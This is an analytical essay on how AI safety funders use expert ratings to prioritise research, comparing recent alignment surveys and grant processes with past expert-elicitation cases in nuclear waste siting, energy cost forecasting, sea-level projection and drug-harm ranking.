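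The rank of the top project on cost-effectiveness, an online hub of security resources, is even more fragile. The same kind of reconstruction shows that 12 people rated its importance and only one gave it a 5. That rating supplied 100 of the project's 105 points. If it had been a 4, the project's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to 0.33, and the project would have dropped out of the top ten.

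The steep scale may still be right, because a flat scale would hide the difference if some projects are 100 times as important as others. But with a steep scale, the average depends mostly on how many people give the top score, and a dozen raters are too few to measure that well. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may amplify extreme ratings.

The cost-effectiveness formula assumes that a new project would contribute the same share as each existing one. It counts a small company and a national programme equally if both are large enough to make substantial progress, and it omits secret work. It also favours uncrowded topics so strongly that the two rankings have little in common. By the paper's scores, developing ways to assess and audit the security of AI companies was the only project in the top ten on both.

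Some of that project's authors also have a financial interest in it. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks), and two of them are co-founders with equity. Irregular's researchers helped to design the study. Another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The paper discloses these interests, and the research organisation RAND, which also took part, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. Even with this disclosure, readers can't tell whether a different organiser would have started from the same list of projects or invited the same people.

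### A large Delphi study of risks

In the largest of these exercises, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks, rather than research, over three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

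They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
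| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Even with this many experts, the intervals overlap so much that the order of the four is uncertain. Rankings also depend on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th on severity, but eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. The two questions differed in raters as well as wording, since only people with relevant expertise judged severity.

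Saeri and colleagues warn against reading figures like those in the last column as a measure of what research can achieve. A funder who did so might conclude that work on AI races would be especially effective. But large risks have more room to fall, and each expert had to imagine what the pragmatic efforts would be, which could be mainly regulation. They did not ask the experts which measures would work or how hard each risk is to reduce, so the study can help a funder decide which dangers deserve attention but not which agenda would address them.

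### Alignment researchers on their own field

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found each of the broad research directions taken from the 2023 edition of the Arb review. The three work at AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, and recruited nearly all respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong.

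Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Practical methods such as fine-tuning and removing deception came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. Theoretical work came last. Most respondents did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

A rating of "promising" is as ambiguous as any other single score, and it can quickly become outdated. For example, Chen and colleagues' later results with automated researchers might have changed some answers about having AI do the research.

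Respondents also accurately predicted how their colleagues would rate each direction, so the ranking was common knowledge in the community, and someone could have reported it without examining any of the agendas. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. Their data can't show whether the majority is right, and they say openly that they favour neglected approaches, most of which would fall into the unpopular theoretical group.

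### Putting numbers on past grants

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine grants four years after the foundation made them, whereas people in the other exercises judged broad topics or proposed projects. The researchers estimated how many times as valuable one grant had been as another, counting only what would not have happened without the money. Some results were already known, which should have made the task easier than rating future work.

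The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants compared grants in pairs, using an app that turned their answers into a value for each grant.
2. They estimated the values again by sorting the grants into categories and comparing each grant with a reference grant. They then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
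4. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates.

The 90% intervals that one person gave for the same grant using the two methods often did not overlap. Sempere thinks the intervals were generally too narrow. Some participants may have estimated a grant's expected value, which can be known fairly precisely, while others considered the full range of what it might have achieved.

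An earlier exercise, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, found similar inconsistency. Six people from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, compared 15 research documents. One participant's step-by-step comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but the same person put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. The six ranked the documents in similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. The ratio between the values each person gave their most and least valuable documents ranged from about $10^5$ to more than $10^{12}$.

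After the discussion in the grants experiment, the participants' estimates mostly agreed, in the sense that their intervals overlapped. But the intervals for one grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000, the last of which would overlap with almost any estimate. Sempere regards convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests comparing the estimates with those of a separate group, much as Baig and colleagues did.

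Many participants put most of the total value on one grant and considered several others nearly worthless. One gave 71% of the value to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the politics of AI, though that grant was less than half the size of the two largest grants. If value is really this concentrated, a funder gains much more from spotting the best grant than from ranking the rest correctly.

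For important decisions, Sempere recommends writing out how a grant is supposed to work and estimating each step. A rough example for the Oxford grant multiplies a 12% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a 5-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a good outcome. Sempere gives the result as 0.081%, but these numbers multiply to 0.16%. Readers can catch errors like this because the method shows each step, which a bare rating does not.

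### Where the exercises agree

| Exercise | Raters | What they rated | What they judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | 105 research areas | Agreement that a solution would matter and that $10 million would bring progress |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14, plus 7 for effort | 68 security projects | Importance and effort |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 24 risks | Probability of each level of harm |
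| Berg and colleagues | About 125 | Broad research directions | How promising each one is |
| Sempere | 6 | 9 past grants | Relative value |

Experts rated evaluations highly and theory poorly in both surveys of research areas. The two-year condition may have lowered theory's ratings in the 2025 survey, but the 2024 survey gave the same result without it. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys, because both surveys drew on the same small field, whose members already knew which directions were popular.

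The results for interpretability are less clear. It ranked near the top in 2024, when it was rated as a single direction, but in 2025 its parts ranged from 13th place for validating and applying methods to 60th for analysing features and circuits. Whether experts favour interpretability therefore depends on the kind of work a funder is considering.

Confidential computing and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) scored high on importance in both the 2025 survey and the security workshop, but much lower on tractability in the survey and on cost-effectiveness in the workshop. This agreement is more informative because the workshop drew heavily on cybersecurity specialists, while most survey respondents worked in machine learning or computer science.

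The Delphi experts put the centralisation of power among the most severe risks. The 2025 survey had only one matching research area, which was among those dropped from its ranking for lack of ratings.

### Why the rankings cannot be merged

Averaging an item's ranks across the exercises would combine answers to different questions. Confidential computing ranked 23rd of 76 on promise, fourth of 68 on importance, and last on cost-effectiveness among the 20 projects whose scores Gekker and colleagues published. An average of these ranks would depend mainly on which of the workshop's two lists the analyst used. Converting the scores to a common scale would not help, because the average security project may differ greatly in value from the average research area.

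The value of research depends on both the size of a risk and how much of it the research would remove. But multiplying the Delphi probabilities by the importance ratings would count the size of the risk twice, because the people who rated importance had already considered it. The two groups also used different thresholds, one starting at 100 deaths and the other at a million.

How much research areas appear to differ depends on the response scale. Promise scores ranged from 4.7 to 21.3, so the best area looks less than five times as good as the worst. On the security workshop's scale, a 5 was worth 100 times as much as a 3. When participants could name any ratio, their ratings of 15 documents spanned a factor of at least 100,000. Merging the rankings would require assuming, without evidence, that one of these scales is right about the size of the differences.

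Organisers could make future surveys comparable by including the same five or six agendas in each, describing them in the same words, and asking some of the same people to answer more than one survey. The shared answers would show how a score on one survey's scale translates to another's.

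## Case histories from nuclear waste, energy, sea level and drug policy

The surveys of alignment research are too recent to show how decision-makers use expert ratings. Governments have used similar methods on other uncertain questions since the 1980s. In five of these cases, readers can trace the experts' numbers to the decision, and in one of the five they can also compare the forecasts with the outcome.

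### Five sites for American nuclear waste

A 1982 law required the US Department of Energy to find a place to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel. The Department had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the president for detailed testing, which meant digging shafts and studying the rock at depth. Testing might cost as much as $1 billion per site (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*).

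In December 1984 the Department published draft rankings from three quick scoring methods. Reviewers objected that two of them had no firm theoretical basis and that the third, a weighted sum, did not follow accepted procedure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) describes a stricter version of the weighted sum. The analysis then had four steps:

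1. Experts judged how much radioactive material each site might release in the first 10,000 years after closure and in the next 90,000, both under expected conditions and after disruptive events.
2. For the period before closure, they estimated 14 effects: eight kinds of death, three kinds of environmental damage, the disruption of local communities, and two costs.
3. Managers at the Department set exchange rates. A worker's death counted as much as $1 million of cost, a death among the public as much as $4 million, and the worst level of community disruption as much as $500 million.
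4. The analysts converted all effects before closure into dollars. They then combined the result with the score for the period after closure, trying every possible weighting of the two.

All five sites looked almost perfect after closure, with scores between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100. Even at Hanford, the worst, the expected releases were only 0.2% of the legal limit. The order therefore depended on the effects before closure, which the U.S. Department of Energy (1986) gives in millions of dollars:

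| Site | Deaths | Environment and communities | Costs | Total | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | Yes |

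The sites differed by up to $5.45 billion in cost, but by no more than $158 million in everything else. Even valuing each life 25 times as highly did not change their order. The Department explained that earlier screening had removed sites with poor safety or environmental prospects but had ignored cost. The same can happen with a funder's shortlist, because a criterion used to draw up the list will no longer separate the options on it.

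In May 1986 the U.S. Department of Energy recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which the analysis had ranked first, third and last. Hanford had come last at every weighting of the two periods. The Department's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives two main reasons for departing from the ranking.

One of the Department's arguments was that cost was among the least important considerations in the official siting guidelines. If costs are left out, Hanford has the best total before closure. But calling cost unimportant does not determine how much weight it should get, and the sites differed far more in cost than in anything else. The Department's better argument was that the cost estimates were rough and that the country would pay those costs only where it built a repository, whereas testing cost about the same at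 every site.

The other reason was to test different kinds of rock. Yucca Mountain is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, Hanford sits on basalt, and the other three sites are in salt. Testing all three kinds ensured that a flaw common to salt would not rule out every candidate. Scoring each site separately cannot capture this benefit, because it depends on which sites are chosen together. The foreword to the analysis warned that the three best individual sites might not make the best set of three.

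Requiring three kinds of rock, though, put Yucca Mountain and Hanford on the list whatever their scores, and left only a choice among the salt sites. Richton Dome was $650 million cheaper than Deaf Smith, which was better by the equivalent of $10 million on everything else. The Department chose Deaf Smith because it ranked in the top three under more combinations of the criteria.

A Nevada newsletter from December 1985, *Where Should High-Level Nuclear Waste Be Stored*, already lists the Department's leading choices, which are in the same three states. The formal analysis therefore did not change the selection. Outsiders could not tell whether the Department had weighed the new results and confirmed its earlier view or had looked for reasons to keep it.

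The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the governors of Washington and Texas announced legal action, and that Washington's governor called the selection a "political decision". The same day, the Department also indefinitely postponed its search for a second repository. According to the headline of ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), the postponement endangered the entire programme.

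Critics also questioned whose values the analysis used. In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle point out that the values came from five of the Department's own managers. They repeated the part of the analysis covering the period before closure with the values of 15 environmental studies students, keeping the Department's estimates for each site. Richton Dome now ranked first, followed by Deaf Smith, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon. The students cared much less about cost than the managers did, and some could not name a cost that would be too high.

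Weiner and Quiggle take this as evidence that the ranking depends strongly on who supplies the values. The ranking does, but the same three sites lead under both sets of values, and Hanford is not among them. Both sets therefore lead to the same choice of three sites to test, which differs from the Department's choice.

Congress ended the comparison in 1987 by choosing Yucca Mountain as the only site for further study. Weiner and Quiggle note that no methodical analysis supported this choice. An official in Texas's nuclear waste office told the Texas Observer (1988) that the choice had compromised the programme's scientific basis. The Department applied for a licence in 2008 and abandoned the project two years later. The country still has no repository for this waste, so nobody knows how accurate the experts' estimates were.

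### Britain's committee on radioactive waste

British policy on radioactive waste had also stalled. The government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) in 2003 and asked it for recommendations that would protect people and the environment and inspire public confidence. The committee compared methods of managing the waste, rather than sites as the American analysts had, and left the choice of a site until later.

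The committee began with a long list of options, including firing the waste into space, and cut it down to variants of long-term storage and deep burial. Specialists scored the remaining options on criteria such as safety, security, cost and the burden on future generations. The committee's members set swing weights after hearing from citizens' panels and other interested groups. They then compared the options again by discussion alone. This was a check on the MCDA, but not an independent one, because the same people made both judgments and already knew the scores.

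Deep burial did better than storage under a wide range of weights. In 2006 the committee recommended deep burial, with safe storage until a site was ready and a site search limited to communities willing to take part. The government accepted the main recommendations within months.

In *Nuclear risk management on stage*, Alec Morton, Mara Airoldi and Lawrence Phillips, who worked on the MCDA, describe the recommendations as remarkably well received. But ministers dismissed one scientist from the committee in 2005 and another resigned, and both complained that the committee gave science too little weight. The committee also handled uncertainty less thoroughly than it handled consultation.

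Public confidence was half of the brief, so a good reception counts as an achievement. But agreement on burial as a general method lasted only until a site had to be chosen. Cumbria's county council voted in 2013 to withdraw from the search, although two of its district councils wanted to continue, and the government started again in 2018. It will take centuries to learn whether burial contains the waste.

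The British and American cases differ in when people outside the organisation had a say. CoRWM consulted the public before it set the weights, so critics could influence them. In the American case, outsiders could comment on the drafts, but the Department's managers supplied the values, and opponents took their objections to court.

### Energy costs, forecast and observed

Energy technology allows the best check on elicited forecasts because costs are easy to measure and change noticeably within ten years. In a typical study, each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate of a technology's cost in a future year. Many studies collect these estimates for several levels of public research funding, to estimate what extra money would achieve.

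In 2007 the US National Research Council recommended that the Department of Energy use expert panels in dividing its research budget. The Council had tried this on several programmes. Panels estimated the chance that each programme would meet its technical goals with government money and without it, and the value of success under different assumptions about energy markets. In its simplest form, the calculation is

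$$V = (p_1 - p_0)\,B - C,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of success with and without the programme, $B$ is the benefit of success and $C$ is the cost. Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million and would each bring benefits of $2 billion. One has a 90% chance of success but would have an 85% chance without public money, so it only breaks even. The other has a 25% chance instead of 5%, and is worth $300 million. A panel that rated only the chance of success would have preferred the first.

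Nobody can observe $p_0$ for a programme that received its money, so these valuations are hard to check. Cost forecasts are easier. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took elicited forecasts for six energy technologies and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. They also calculated what simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models follow one of two rules:

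$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b} \quad\text{(Wright's law)}, \qquad C(t) = C_0\,e^{-kt} \quad\text{(Moore's law)}.$$

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total installed capacity doubles. If the fall is 20% per doubling, three doublings cut the cost by 49%. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' 90% ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both the experts' and the models' median forecasts were too high for five of the six.

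The fact that five of the six medians were too high is not much evidence by itself. If each median had an even chance of being too high and the errors were independent, at least five of six would be too high 11% of the time. The errors were not independent, because government support and growing markets pushed down the costs of several technologies at once. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better for most technologies. The experts' narrow ranges are a more general problem. Their forecasts for 2030, which nobody can check yet, also mostly have narrower ranges than the models' forecasts.

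Surveys of wind power experts show how large the errors can be. In 2020 Ryan Wiser and colleagues repeated a survey they had run in 2015, and published the results in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. The new panel expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, to about half of what the 2015 panel had predicted for that year. So around 2020 wind power already cost about 79% (0.50/0.63) to 98% (0.50/0.51) of what the 2015 panel had expected it to cost in 2050.

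The 2020 panel seems to have learned from this. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that the panel's forecasts for onshore wind agreed well with the long-term historical trend and were slightly more optimistic than several other forecasts. The panel's high-cost scenario allowed for slower progress and even rising costs in the near term.

Experts are sometimes too optimistic about technology, so an organiser cannot correct for such errors by assuming that they are always too pessimistic. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. Across the energy studies, experts from private companies were generally more confident than academics and officials. Higher research spending consistently lowered the experts' best-case cost estimates, but it sometimes widened their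 ranges, perhaps because more ambitious research can fail.

Asking experts about a technology's traits instead of its cost may work better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The tests were easier than real forecasting because the people who designed them knew how those technologies had turned out. Still, experts judge only what they can see now, and the forecast comes from past cost data. Alignment has no comparable record yet, but raters could describe traits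 of each agenda, such as whether its tests need stronger models, and organisers could later check which traits went with success.

### Ice sheets and the effect of weights

In 2010, physical models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets were too uncertain to show how much the ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) therefore invited 26 experts to give their own estimates, and 13 completed surveys in both 2010 and 2012. The experts gave a median and a 90% range for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, and Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts by Cooke's method.

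The pooled median for sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected much less in 2007. Adding glaciers and the expansion of warming water gave a total of 33 to 132 cm.

The weights were based on only four calibration questions, and Bamber and Aspinall write that they would have preferred more. Four questions can hardly separate good experts from bad ones. The highest possible calibration score is 0.84, and an expert whose 90% ranges miss two of the four true values, one above the range and one below, still scores 0.25.

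Experts in the survey estimated the probability that the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend and not a natural fluctuation, and the group's answer depended on the weights. With equal weights, the average was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Perhaps the best experts had changed their minds, or a few people had so much weight that small changes in their answers moved the average.

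de Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the same answers. They found that the high end of the range depended on a few experts who had given very high estimates and happened to receive a lot of weight. It also depended on how the analyst fits a curve through each set of three numbers, which means choosing a lowest possible value that no expert had stated:

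| Treatment of the same expert answers | Ice-sheet contribution by 2100 with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
| --- | --- |
| Performance weights, as Bamber and Aspinall published it | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, curve fitted exactly to all three numbers | 117 cm |
| Performance weights, lowest possible rate set at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| Equal weights, keeping the spread of opinion | 53 cm |

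The drop from 84 to 53 cm can't all be attributed to the weights, because de Vries and van de Wal also changed the pooling method. They give 53 cm as the middle of a wide range, from 38 to 77 cm, which reflects the experts' disagreement. They complain that publishing a single number hid how little the experts agreed. The difference matters to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, and none of these ways of treating the experts' judgments is obviously wrong.

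The 2013 paper was influential nonetheless. Cooke, who is not a neutral judge of how his own method was received, wrote in *Resources* (2016) that *Nature Climate Change* had chosen the paper as one of ten articles to represent five years of research, and that testing the experts had eased other scientists' suspicion.

Bamber and colleagues (2019) used 16 calibration questions in a second, larger study. They found that a total sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 lies within the 90% range if emissions stay high. That is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's 2013 report. Even with four times as many questions, some experts' weights depended heavily on which questions the analysts used.

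The IPCC used these results in its 2021 report, but separately from its main projections. It gave a likely range of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre of sea level rise for very high emissions, then added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. It assigned low confidence to the higher figure. Because the IPCC did not merge the expert and model estimates into one distribution, planners who can tolerate little risk could use the expert estimate and others could rely on the models.

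The forecasts can't be fully tested until 2100. Satellites measure ice loss every year, but this is only a partial test, because the experts gave a rate for the end of the century and Bamber and Aspinall assumed how the rate would change before then.

### Ranking the harms of drugs

British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, supposedly according to harm, and a drug's class determines the penalties. The psychiatrist David Nutt chaired the council that advises ministers on these classes until October 2009, when the home secretary dismissed him for publicly criticising the government's policy. Nutt then founded an independent committee of scientists. Its best-known work is *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), by Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, who had also worked on CoRWM's analysis. Critics had objected to an earlier ranking by Nutt and colleagues because it gave nine criteria equal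 weight.

Committee members and two invited specialists met for one day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. On each criterion, the group gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the others in proportion. The group then set swing weights, which gave harm to users 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

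| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol, which is legal, came first by a wide margin. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20 and ecstasy 9, although ecstasy is in the same legal class as heroin.

The weights were an obvious target, since another group might have cared more about users. Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that the weights were judgments, and replied that only large changes would alter the order much. The table bears this out for first place. Alcohol gets 26 of the 46 available points for harm to users and 46 of the 54 for harm to others, while crack gets 37 and 17. If $w$ is the weight on harm to users, crack overtakes alcohol when

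$$\tfrac{37}{46}\,w + \tfrac{17}{54}\,(1-w) > \tfrac{26}{46}\,w + \tfrac{46}{54}\,(1-w),$$

which requires $w$ to be above 69%. Few people who accept the scores would go that far.

The more serious objections were about what the scores measured. Alcohol does so much harm to others partly because so many people drink. If 100 times as many people use alcohol as use heroin, heroin does about 46 times as much harm to others per user. A health minister deciding where to spend money may need the total, but a parent or a judge may care more about the harm per user. Changing the 16 weights can't convert total harm into harm per user.

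Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued in 2011 that no single ranking of harm could be a sound basis for drug laws, because lawmakers need to know how a change in the law would change the harm. Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham objected that some of the harm comes from the law itself. Heroin users risk infection and overdose partly because they buy a product of unknown strength from criminals. A high score for heroin might therefore be a reason for either strict or looser control.

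Nutt and colleagues had already conceded that a better model would separate the harm of drugs from the harm of controlling them. In reply to Caulkins and colleagues, Nutt argued that the possibility of a better model was no reason to reject a good one. Governments already rank drugs when they put them into classes, and an open ranking with visible weights is easier to criticise than a hidden one. Nutt's reply is a good defence of publishing the analysis, but it does not answer the objection that a ranking of harms leaves out the effects of a policy.

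In 2015, a panel of 40 experts from across the European Union scored alcohol at 72, heroin at 55 and crack at 50. These scores are close to the earlier British ones, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the panel used the same criteria, Nutt and Phillips helped run the study, and the British scores were already famous. The British government did not revise its drug classes to match the ranking.

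### How alignment compares

The five cases differ from alignment, and from each other, in ways that affect how far their lessons carry over:

| Case | Can people observe the outcome? | Do the options stay fixed? | Do the experts have a stake? | Did the result bind the decision-maker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US waste sites | No, because nobody built a repository | Yes | Yes, the Department's own managers set the values | No |
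| UK waste methods | Not for centuries | Mostly | Some did | No, but the government accepted it |
| Energy costs | Yes, within ten years | No, designs improve | Often | No |
| Ice sheets | Partly, from yearly measurements | Not a choice among options | Little | No |
| Drug harms | Each harm separately, but not the total | Yes, but laws and use change | Some had a public position | No |
| Alignment agendas | Small experiments soon, the main outcome perhaps never | No | Often | Usually not |

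Forecasting errors are much harder to detect in alignment than in energy. The wind experts forecast a clearly defined quantity with decades of data, and their error was clear within five years. A panel that misjudged debate or interpretability as badly might not find out. Alignment funders therefore have more reason than energy planners to ask experts for wide uncertainty ranges.

Ratings become unreliable when the options change. The salt under Deaf Smith County did not change after experts scored it, but manufacturers kept making wind turbines larger and better, so a forecast based on the machines of 2015 soon went out of date. Alignment agendas change even more, since researchers can respond to a low score by dropping the weakest part of an agenda. Raters should therefore judge a dated, written description, and a funder should ask for new ratings when the work no longer fits it.

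Many people who understand an alignment agenda well enough to rate it work on it or on a rival. The energy studies had a similar problem, but observed costs eventually revealed it. In the American waste case, the Department published its scores and trade-offs in full, so outsiders could repeat the calculation with other people's values. An alignment funder can allow the same test with little effort by publishing the same information. If the leading agendas stay the same when outsiders set the weights, as the three leading sites did for the students, an accusation that the weights are biased becomes much weaker. The scores would need a separate check, because the students reused the Department's.

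None of the five results was binding. That was probably right in 1986, when automatically choosing the top three sites would have ignored the benefit of testing different kinds of rock. But the Department did not explain how it had taken that benefit into account until it announced its choice, which matched the one it had favoured before the analysis. A private funder of alignment research can do better, because no legislature will overrule it. Before the scoring, it can write down which considerations besides the scores will count and how far each may override the ranking.

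## From ratings to grants

A funder who has ranked the alignment agendas still has to decide how much to give each one. Giving everything to the top agenda is rarely best, because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the fifth. A research group hires the best available people first, and later money pays for weaker hires or less promising projects. The funder therefore needs to compare what the next million would achieve in each agenda, and it may achieve the most in a lower-ranked one.

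Two agendas can also fail for the same reason. Suppose agendas P and Q each have a 20% chance of success. Both need good interpretability tools, which have a 40% chance of arriving. If the tools arrive, each agenda has an independent 50% chance of working. Funding both gives a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. Agenda R has only a 15% chance of success but doesn't need the tools. Funding P and R gives a 32% chance of at least one success, so R adds more to P than Q does, despite its lower rating.

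In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that the wealth of major AI safety funders is heavily tied to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, many agendas could lose their funding at once. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

A funder may also support an agenda for the information it will produce. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, which its team was the first to fund, when other funders were sceptical of the format. The team made the grant partly to learn whether such videos could work, and the fund now considers it one of its better grants. The example was chosen with the knowledge that it had succeeded, but the reasoning would have been sound even if the videos had failed, because other funders could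 have learned from that too.

### Scores and a threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million in total. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, explains how it chooses. One manager assesses an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold.

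The threshold depends on the money available. It was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, then rose to 2.9 when donations fell and applications improved. The ARM Fund, which focuses on AI risk, uses the same procedure with a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".

To show donors what more money would buy, the fund's managers ranked six months of real applications by score and blended them into fictional but typical ones:

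| Budget for six months | Example of a grant that this budget would add |
| --- | --- |
| $100,000 | Four months of a vital senior contractor's time at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
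| $7.5 million | A year of theoretical research for a PhD whose earlier grant produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers don't consider very important ($2,000) |

A donor who gives when the fund already has $5 million pays for grants like those in the last two rows, no matter how good the fund's best grants are.

The managers score precisely only near the threshold. They are mainly judging how likely a grant is to deserve funding, so a grant rated 4 need not be twice as valuable as one rated 2. These scores are good enough for deciding whether to fund a $40,000 stipend, but they would be a poor way to decide whether an agenda should get $1 million or $5 million, because they include no estimate of what the extra $4 million would do.

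### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, asks for that estimate directly. Its S-process (the S stands for "simulation") works like this:

1. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received any given amount.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
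3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it is to let each one direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, a recommender gives a little money to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curve.
5. The funder may adjust the final amounts.

The curves can reward applicants for asking for more than they need. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10, draws a straight line down to zero at the last dollar the applicant could use, and stops funding when the value falls to 4. An applicant who claims to need $200,000 gets $120,000, and one who claims to need $1 million gets $600,000. The recommender therefore has to work out how much an applicant could use instead of copying the figure from the application.

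In 2025, twelve recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund worked in three tracks, with six people on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which about $29 million was for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The freedom track directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The fund also created an artificial recommender, which directed $3.58 million using the average of everyone else's curves, with each person given equal influence.

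The money reached three organisations in different ways. FAR AI is a research nonprofit, METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Hubinger's former employer.

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Averaged recommender | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
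| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

FAR AI got most of its money through the average, while nearly all of MIRI's money came from the freedom track. MIRI's zero from the average doesn't mean the average recommender thought it worthless. Once MIRI had received $1.5 million from that track, the average recommender may have preferred to spend the next dollar elsewhere.

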